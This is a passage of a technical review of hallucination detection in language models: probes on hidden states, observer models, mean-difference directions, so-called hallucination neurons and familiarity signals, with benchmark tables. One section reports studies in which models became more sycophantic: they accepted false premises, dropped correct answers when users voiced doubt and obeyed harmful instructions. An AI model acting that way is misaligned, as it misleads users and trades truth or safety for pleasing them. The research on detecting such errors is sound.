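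During training, ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The token-by-token term first gives the probe a training signal at every position, and the span term later lets it concentrate on the token that carries the error. The weight *w*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 everywhere else, so that the many ordinary words don't dominate the sum. This weighting also limits the damage from fabrications that the labeller missed, since they are treated as ordinary words with a label of 0.

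### Results on long answers

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues trained one purely linear version and another with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers and trained together with the probe. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

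| Test | Output confidence | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples disagree in meaning, does much worse on long answers than on short ones. For the long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. The method probably did poorly there because an unfinished sentence such as "She also worked in" has many true continuations, so the samples can disagree even when the model has the facts right.

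The comparison may also favour the probes, because the same labeller produced their training labels and the test labels for long answers. A probe can raise its score by learning the labeller's patterns, which semantic entropy cannot do.

An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many missed fabrications and false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 10% of correct entities, the adapter version catches 72% of fabricated entities on LongFact, and the linear probe catches 65%. If one entity in ten were fabricated, then among 1,000 entities the adapter version would catch 72 of the 100 fabrications and flag 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 44% of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues judge this performance too unreliable for production use.

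Adapters also change the model that writes the answer, whereas a linear probe leaves its weights unchanged. On the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1, the adapter setting that Obeso and colleagues used for most of their results raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89, but GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. When the researchers added a strong penalty for shifts in the model's next-token probabilities, GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers 53% of the time, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

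Asking the model is a simpler alternative that needs no access to hidden states. Obeso and colleagues pointed to a sentence in the model's answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped.

### Transfer to other kinds of answer

Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes on HealthBench or MATH, so those rows of the table test how well the probes transfer. The MATH result is the more surprising, since a worked solution has no names or dates to look up. For MATH, they compared the highest token score in each solution with whether the final answer was right. They suggest that the probes pick up a broader signal of correctness than the labels covered.

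The linear probe's advantage was less consistent on the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy slightly beat the probe on MATH (0.852 against 0.845), and the entropy of the next-token probabilities beat it on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92). Errors were also easier to detect in the trivia test than in ordinary trivia, because the test included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

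Short answers to trivia questions are easy to label for training because the correct answers are known. But probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many examples they had. Probes trained on long answers did less than 0.05 worse on short answers than probes trained on short ones. Short question-and-answer tests are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will do on a page of text.

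The method does not target every kind of error. Obeso and colleagues designed the labels for single items, and half of the spans have five tokens or fewer. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year both exist, but their link to the person may be false. The labeller sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases. Obeso and colleagues also did not train on answers that contradict a supplied document.

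### Scoring whole claims

Han and colleagues score an answer only after it is finished, which lets them judge relations as well as names. GPT-4o-mini first splits the answer into self-contained claims and records which words each came from. The researchers then feed each claim separately to a language model and take the hidden state at the claim's last token. A linear probe or a set of decision trees uses that hidden state to estimate the probability that the claim is true, and the method assigns this probability to the original words. The false claim that Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy got a probability of 0.48, just under one half.

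They trained the probes on claims about LongFact topics, with labels from tools that check claims by searching, and tested them on biographies of 30 people or other subjects. The AUROC rose with the size of the model:

| Model | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 0.758 |

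A model 135 times larger scored about three points higher. Each score has a margin of error of roughly one point, so the overall rise is clearer than any single step up in model size. The claims also differed between models, because each was tested on its own answers. The scores are lower than those of Obeso and colleagues, but the tests and labels differ, and Han and colleagues trained each probe on only 1,500 to 4,500 claims.

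The probes' main advantage is that they need less computation. They beat semantic entropy and matched a method that draws up to ten answers and graphs which claims recur in which answers. On the 405-billion-weight model, that method needed over 100 times as many arithmetic operations as the probes. Every method in the comparison still needs a helper model to split the answer into claims, a step that Han and colleagues call a bottleneck and a source of inconsistency.

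Han and colleagues take hidden states from a model as it reads a rewritten claim, not as it writes the original sentence, even when the same model wrote the answer. A different model can also do the reading. On claims by the 405-billion-weight model, probes on the 8- and 70-billion-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.77, no worse than the 0.76 from a probe on the 405-billion-weight model itself, but the 3-billion-weight model reached only 0.70. Results were weaker on text from closed systems. On GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 with the smallest reader to 0.71 with the largest, and on three other closed systems it ranged from 0.55 to 0.73.

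Obeso and colleagues found the same kind of transfer between five open models. When they used a detector built on one model to check text from a second, it usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of the second model's own detector.

### Detectors that read another model's text

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already built a detector this way in *A Single Direction of Truth*. A separate model, which they call the observer, reads a source text followed by a sentence that may or may not agree with it, and a linear probe classifies the sentence from the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. They report F1, which combines hit rate and precision and is 1 for a perfect detector. The F1 was 0.99 on one set of news summaries and 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicts the plot, for example by sending a bald character for a haircut. A larger observer raised the story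 score to 0.84. However, other language models had written all the errors on request, and these may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones.

In *Grounding Probes* (October 2026), Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski tested the idea on mistakes that models made without being asked to. They write that they know of no earlier work that probed a model other than the one that generated the response, but O'Neill and colleagues had already done this. Their data come from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked every unsupported passage.

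Their observer reads the document, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating any text. The probe averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at a middle layer and returns one probability for the whole answer, so it can't identify which words are false. Averaging scored at least 0.07 higher than reading a single token in every comparison. With thousands of entries per hidden state as inputs and 15,090 training answers, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training set but only about 0.80 on new answers. Compressing each average to 512 numbers first raised the score on new answers to 0.89.

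The AUROC on 2,700 new answers ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers with 3 to 14 billion weights. LettuceDetect, a detector that reads the text and marks unsupported spans, had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same answers. Averaging its scores with the best probe's gave an AUROC of 0.924. One observer pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds.

The pooled score somewhat overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations. Some of the six models that wrote the answers hallucinate far more than others, and ranking their answers as more suspect raises the probe's score. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each model's answers, the best probe averaged 0.857, with 0.81 on GPT-4's answers and 0.92 on Llama-2-13B's. Leaving one model's answers out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Performance varied more with the kind of task. On another benchmark, HaluEval,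 the probe scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether the answer contained anything the document did not support. These verdicts had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.17 below the probe's on the same model. They tried only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap, but the result agrees with what Obeso and colleagues found when they questioned models about long answers.

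Small reader models detect fabricated details almost as well as large ones. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and their best RAGTruth scores ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. Two groups of measurements, both of the reader's attention to the source document, made up over 88% of what one classifier relied on. This suggests that the detector mostly measures whether the answer matches something in the document.

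Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, also from October, return to individual tokens, using a classifier that labels each one as correct, as the start of a hallucination or as its continuation. Only 2.4% of tokens in their main test are starts, so they report the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision across all hit rates. A random guess scores 0.024. A classifier on the hidden states of SmolLM2, the 1.7-billion-weight model that wrote the text, scored 0.36. One on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, reading the same text, scored 0.47.

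Gemma 2 may be the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also ran SmolLM2 on text generated by the larger Mistral-7B. The best classifier scored 0.242 on SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 on Mistral's own. This small difference is inconclusive because the test text contained only 57 starts, the researchers ran each classifier once, and two of the simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. The method also needs too much memory to run while a model generates text.

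### Detectors without the writer's or reader's hidden states

A detector can find many of the same errors from the words alone. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes each word of a RAGTruth answer with 33 numbers, such as whether it appears in the document, whether a second model classifies its sentence as following from the document, and how unlikely it is according to a small language model. Scoring each word separately from these numbers gave an AUROC of 0.73, while a small network that reads the whole sequence in both directions reached 0.84.

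The gain comes largely from hallucinated words occurring in runs. A word has a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the previous word was, compared with 0.6% if the previous word was correct. A confident score on one word is therefore evidence about its neighbours. Probes that score each token separately use this evidence only to the extent that the hidden states already carry information from earlier words.

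In mathematics there is often no document to check an answer against. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, retrained small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to mark the wrong tokens in solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Four other models supplied the training labels. Measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3, the retrained models reached an F1 of 0.60 to 0.69 on flawed solutions, while QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, reached 0.51 to 0.56. The smallest model had scored under 0.10 before retraining. After retraining, it raised more false alarms than QwQ-32B, flagging 5% to 11% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with under 1% for QwQ-32B.

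### What a second reader can judge

Part of the signal that probes find, then, is a judgement about the text that any capable reader could make. This is easiest to understand when the answer is supposed to follow a document, because the reader has all the evidence. To judge facts about the world, the reader has to know them already. Obeso and colleagues found that all their detectors did better on text by smaller models, and suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller detector cannot confirm.

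A model's hidden states might still contain information about its own errors that no other model reading its text has. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states at the end of the question or those of a different model reading the same question. On the full test sets, probes using the other model's hidden states did as well as those using the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics.

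But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict another's errors just by recognising hard questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did about 5% better than probes on the other model's, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they did no better. The advantage on facts appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which fits the signal coming from fact recall. These probes read only the question, so the experiment does not test how well a model can judge a finished answer.

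Because a probe on one model can flag mistakes in another model's text, users of closed systems can check the answers they receive by running a small open model over them, which takes an extra pass. This transfer also limits what a flag tells us about correction. If a probe on Gemma flags a mistake in SmolLM2's text, the right answer may be in Gemma's weights or in the document, and the flag is no evidence that SmolLM2 ever had it. The same is true of a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, if a probe on another model would have worked as well.

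## How the signal is spread over layers and neurons

A probe's score does not show where in the model the hallucination signal comes from. If the signal came from one direction or a handful of neurons, those would be the obvious things to change, but changing a few neurons should have little effect if the signal is spread over thousands.

### The difference between the means

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of the signal lies along a single direction. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on prepared correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and two dialogue datasets. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they computed the direction as the difference between the mean last-token hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers. They then compared classifiers that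 used only this direction, the hidden state with this direction removed, or the full hidden state.

| What the classifier uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| The mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Full hidden state, logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Full hidden state, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Hidden state with the mean difference removed | 0.499 |

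The two groups are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the direction of their mean difference, although this direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states.

The 0.499 would come out near 0.5 for any two groups, so it doesn't show that the whole signal lies along one direction. Removing the mean difference leaves both groups with the same mean, and a theorem in *LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores its input. The theorem covers only the loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some linear score might still rank the groups better than chance. However, training a probe to minimise the loss does not favour such a score.

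A probe can need one direction and still perform much worse with that direction alone than with the full hidden state. For example, suppose the first entry of each hidden state is the signal (0 for correct, 1 for false) plus some noise, and the second entry is only that noise.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score along the mean difference | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |
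| Correct | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| False | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The true answers have mean (0, 0) and the false answers have mean (1, 0), so a score along the mean difference depends only on the first entry. The false answer scores higher in 6 of the 9 pairs of one true and one false answer, an AUROC of 0.67. Removing that direction leaves only the second entry, which has the same values in both groups and so gives an AUROC of 0.5. But subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise and separates the groups perfectly.

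In a real hidden state, the noise is correlated across thousands of entries. If it has the same pattern in both groups, the best linear weights are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. For 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, and Lee and colleagues had roughly 3,300 to 16,000 training examples to estimate them from. Shrinking the estimate towards a matrix with no correlations gave an AUROC of 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. They suggest that the rest comes from distributions that aren't bell-shaped or from the way the penalty favours useful entries, but they did not test which.

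So the phrase "mean shift" is accurate, but using the shift well requires the whole hidden state. It does not seem to require a more elaborate classifier, since a small neural network with 256 units scored within 0.002 of the penalised linear probe in all nine combinations.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve more complex designs. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth has no score within a single dataset because it only aligns hidden states between datasets. Many of the eleven replace the hidden state with a summary, which loses the entries that help to cancel noise. One, for example, scored 0.773 using 12 numbers that describe how the length of the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Joining the hidden states of three layers keeps more information but triples the number of weights to fit. This design scored 0.870, below the 0.941 of the middle layer alone, probably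 because of overfitting. Each design tested a particular idea in one listed configuration, so they don't represent published detectors at their best. The fairer comparison is with CLAP, the detector that reads every layer. Lee and colleagues trained it with its original code on the same hidden states, and it scored 0.928, though its makers designed it for answers that a model writes itself.

The direction also changes with the data. The mean differences from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The cosine was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that mixing datasets hurts a single direction much more than a full probe. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction of difference between paired true and false statements had an AUROC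 of 0.792 on one collection of facts, and a full probe had 0.854. With two collections, the direction fell to 0.638 and the probe only to 0.841. All of these are paired tests, which may inflate the scores. For example, the direction that Lee and colleagues found in prepared answers scored 0.477 on answers Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself.

### The best layers

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama and between 14 and 16 for Mistral, which both have 32 layers. For Qwen, which has 28, it was layer 18. The layers next to the best one were almost as good. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. Using a poorly placed layer lowered the score more. Over the nine combinations, the best layer averaged 0.952, the middle layer 0.941 and the last layer 0.918.

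Their method LayerMix uses this band without requiring anyone to know in advance where it is:

1. Train a penalised linear probe on every layer, and score each one by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Retrain those five probes on all the training data and average their predictions.

LayerMix reached 0.954, only 0.002 above the best single layer, and took about 35 seconds on 5,000 examples. Its main benefit is therefore avoiding a bad choice of layer. Someone without labelled data for comparing layers would lose little by using the middle one.

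The best layer for detection varies a good deal between studies, even for the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was layer 18 in Lee and colleagues' tests and about layer 20 in *DRIFT* (2026), which used questions from the web. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found it 85% of the way through the model, at about layer 24. That paper tested seven models, and in the smallest, GPT-2 Small, detection worked best 9% of the way through.

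On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that AUROC on one benchmark rises steadily with depth, from 0.741 at 20% of the layers to 0.898 at 85%. The best layer also depends on the task. Mrykhin and Malykh found that for probes reading the end of the answer, it was typically 15 layers from the end of the model on trivia but 3 on medical questions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives a range of 40% to 90% of a model's depth for three models on four datasets. That range fits most of these results better than "the middle".

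### Hallucination neurons

Lee and colleagues also tested how many entries of the hidden state a probe needs. With 200 well-chosen entries, about 5% of the total, the AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.950 for all entries in the same test. A hundred entries chosen at random gave 0.840. But the most useful entries varied between training splits, and the top-20 lists from five splits had only four entries in common.

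In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict hallucination. These neurons are part of the feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately in each layer, and are not entries of the hidden state. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of these neurons.

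To find neurons associated with hallucination, Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o then marked the words that stated the answer. For each neuron, they computed a contribution score, the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the whole feed-forward output, and averaged it separately over the answer words and the other words. They used these averages to train a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of hallucinated responses from everything else, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

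In Gemma 3 4B, this procedure kept about 0.01% of the neurons, or roughly 35. On new trivia questions, half answered correctly and half wrongly, classifiers using the selected neurons were 70% to 84% accurate across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons usually also did better on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, although for Llama-3.1-8B the random neurons did better on questions about things that don't exist.

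Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or obeyed a harmful instruction. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, with some reversals. Each unit added to the factor raised the rates by about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result of it.

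That is a plausible explanation of why a model guesses instead of declining, but the four tests don't measure whether it gets facts right. The misleading-passage test counts following the passage as a failure, though that would be correct if the question were about the passage.

Changing the selected neurons' activations had almost no effect in tests on factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) set the neurons to zero in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. Tripling their activations had no larger effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the neurons off lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop.

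To find out when the neurons acquire their role, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers trained on finished assistants, unchanged, to the same models before post-training. The classifiers still detected hallucinations well above chance in all six models. The neurons' own weights had also changed less during post-training than those of most other neurons. Both results suggest that the signal dates from pretraining, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining already produces errors. This doesn't distinguish these neurons, though, because ordinary probes reached 0.952 on the three models in Lee and colleagues' main tests, which had not been through post-training either.

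### A few neurons or thousands

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared selected and random feed-forward neurons, using the models' own answers. They read the neurons at the end of the prompt. They ranked each neuron by how much its average signal differed between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, multiplied by the length of the vector the neuron adds to the hidden state. They first gave each probe as many neurons as the hidden state has entries, about 4,000. The AUROCs below are for simple factual prompts.

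| Input to the linear probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Last layer's hidden state | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

At this size, choosing neurons at random was slightly better than choosing them by rank. Selection helped when the probe could use only a few neurons. On TriviaQA, the highest-ranked neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. Sixteen selected neurons were enough to beat a linear probe on the last layer. On TruthfulQA, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons for Mistral and above 128 for Llama, and selection never helped for Qwen. A study of medical questions found a similar pattern, in which random sets matched selected ones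 at about 300 neurons.

These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a few dozen neurons can predict hallucination. Suppose a good neuron's average activation differs between hallucinated and correct answers by 0.75 standard deviations, and an ordinary neuron's by 0.3. If their noise is independent, averaging *n* neurons multiplies this gap, measured in standard deviations, by √*n*. Four good neurons or 25 ordinary ones would then both reach 1.5 standard deviations, an AUROC of about 0.86 if the scores follow a bell curve. Real neurons share much of their noise, so each extra one helps less. In the *NeuroActiSep* tests on TriviaQA, scores were highest with 256 or 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues compared their H-neurons only with random sets of the same small size, and selection helps most when sets are small.

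The two pictures do conflict if "hallucination neurons" means the specific place in the model where hallucination happens. When many neurons rise and fall together, a penalty that pushes weights to zero tends to keep one or two of them and discard the rest, though the discarded ones would have worked almost as well. Cavus and colleagues checked for this in Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 neurons that their version of the method selected on three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave noticeably different sets, and none of the 22 was selected on all three datasets. If the discarded neurons carry the same information, switching off the selected ones leaves most of the signal in place, which may be why doing so had so little effect on the models' factual answers.

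## What the signal tracks: familiarity, fact recall or truth

A probe could separate correct answers from hallucinations equally well by detecting any of at least three things. It may detect whether the answer is true, or whether the subject of the question is familiar, because models make more mistakes about people and places that were rare in their training data. It may also detect whether the model is retrieving a stored association between the subject and the answer rather than guessing.

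True answers, familiar subjects and stored associations usually go together, so most test sets can't show which of the three a probe tracks. The table shows which of four answers an ideal probe for each would flag.

| Answer | Truth probe | Familiarity probe | Retrieval probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu (true, and stored) | No | No | No |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago (false, but the two names often occur together) | Yes | No | No |
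| A wrong guess at the name of Obama's first dentist | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wrong guess at the birthplace of someone the model has never come across | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a test set consists mostly of answers like the first and the last, all three probes score almost perfectly.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a list of many thousands:

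*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

The vectors *d* and the shift *b* are the same for every hidden state, but the numbers *a* vary, and almost all of them are zero for any one state. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature, and a feature is active when its *a* is above zero. Many features are active only in one recognisable kind of context.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of known names on which it was active from the share of unknown names, or the reverse. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, which ruled out features that worked only for cities, for example. The highest-scoring features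 were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Changing these features changed whether the model answered. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name vector to the hidden states of the smaller model's chat version, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-name vector instead made it refuse slightly less often, and it then made up details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. These were large changes to the hidden states, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the states. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusals to a signal that was already there.

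Familiarity also affects fact retrieval. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, retrieve facts from a name's hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name vector lowered that weight even for known names, and adding the known-name vector raised it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the same question, it named a sport, apparently at random.

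The pathway can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-name features were weakly active on that question, and the model eventually declined when the researchers suppressed them. This account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan.

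A probe for familiarity would not flag the Karpathy answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity with accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The questions were about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names of each type. A linear probe at the end of the question separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all four models. But the models, from smallest to largest, answered correctly in all five attempts for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Some of these failures occurred because a strict judge did not allow for answers cut off at 64 tokens. A more lenient judge accepted 6, 16, 24 and 33.

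Among the famous athletes, probes were much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The best probe scored 0.93, in the largest model, but another scored below what shuffled labels could produce. The models also made little use of the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they declined to answer twice and hedged once.

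Whether a model acts on the signal depends on its training. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models, of which only Gemma 4 12B regularly declined to answer. Moving its hidden states against a familiarity direction raised its refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them along it lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The extra answers would probably have been mostly wrong, since the judge accepted none of the unmodified model's answers about the tenth of real entities with the fewest Wikipedia views.

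More recent commercial models also show false familiarity. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognised a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names.

### Warnings before the answer begins

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small neural network to predict whether Llama 2 7B would hallucinate, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the question. Its accuracy averaged 84% over 15 types of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was almost useless, because it nearly always answered yes.

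The labels came from three automatic measures: word overlap with a reference answer, whether the answer logically followed from the source or the reference, and a test that compares texts by asking questions about them. An answer got a label only when all three measures agreed, which left out the borderline cases that are probably hardest to predict.

The network receives the question but not the answer, so its estimate could easily be based on familiarity. Ji and colleagues tested this by asking about BBC news stories from 2020, which were probably in the model's training data, and from 2024, after the model's release. The network distinguished the two groups with 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the groups for length and general meaning, but stories four years apart mention different people and events, so the network may have relied partly on clues to the date.

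Part of the signal also comes from the question rather than the model. Replacing Llama 2's hidden states with those of Mistral 7B reading the same questions lowered accuracy at predicting Llama 2's errors only from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering, and from 76.9% to 73.1% on translation. A network trained to predict errors on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, so the clues it learned from translation did not carry over.

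### Errors that come from fact recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly show whether a model is retrieving something, and not whether what it retrieves is true. They start from an account of fact recall by Mor Geva and colleagues, in which a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" in three steps:

1. The early layers add stored information about Obama to the hidden states of his name.
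2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. The upper layers pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for, which gives "Honolulu".

The same steps can produce an error. The names Obama and Chicago occur together very often in training text, so the model may retrieve "Chicago" instead, arriving at a false answer in the same way as a correct one. The model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, so if the prompt is about her, it has no association to retrieve and may write "Portland" only because Portland is a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues' example of Chicago as a correct answer, that Obama studied there, is itself an error of the first kind. He taught law in Chicago but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

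They tested the idea on two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify an error, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Let *P* be the original probabilities, *Q* those after blocking, and *M* the average of the two. The change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

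JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*),

where the sums run over all possible next tokens. If the model gave two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and blocking changed them to 0.5 and 0.5, then *M* is 0.7 and 0.3 and the divergence is 0.10. If blocking changes nothing, it is zero.

Cheang and colleagues used the average of this divergence over all correct answers as a threshold. They called wrong answers above it "associated" hallucinations, which depend heavily on the name, and those below it "unassociated". Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

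At layer 25 of Llama, the last-token hidden states of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. This makes sense if little information about the person reaches the last token, because the hidden state then mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every person. A detector can learn to recognise the state that unassociated errors share.

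They then trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Output confidence | 0.86 | 0.49 |
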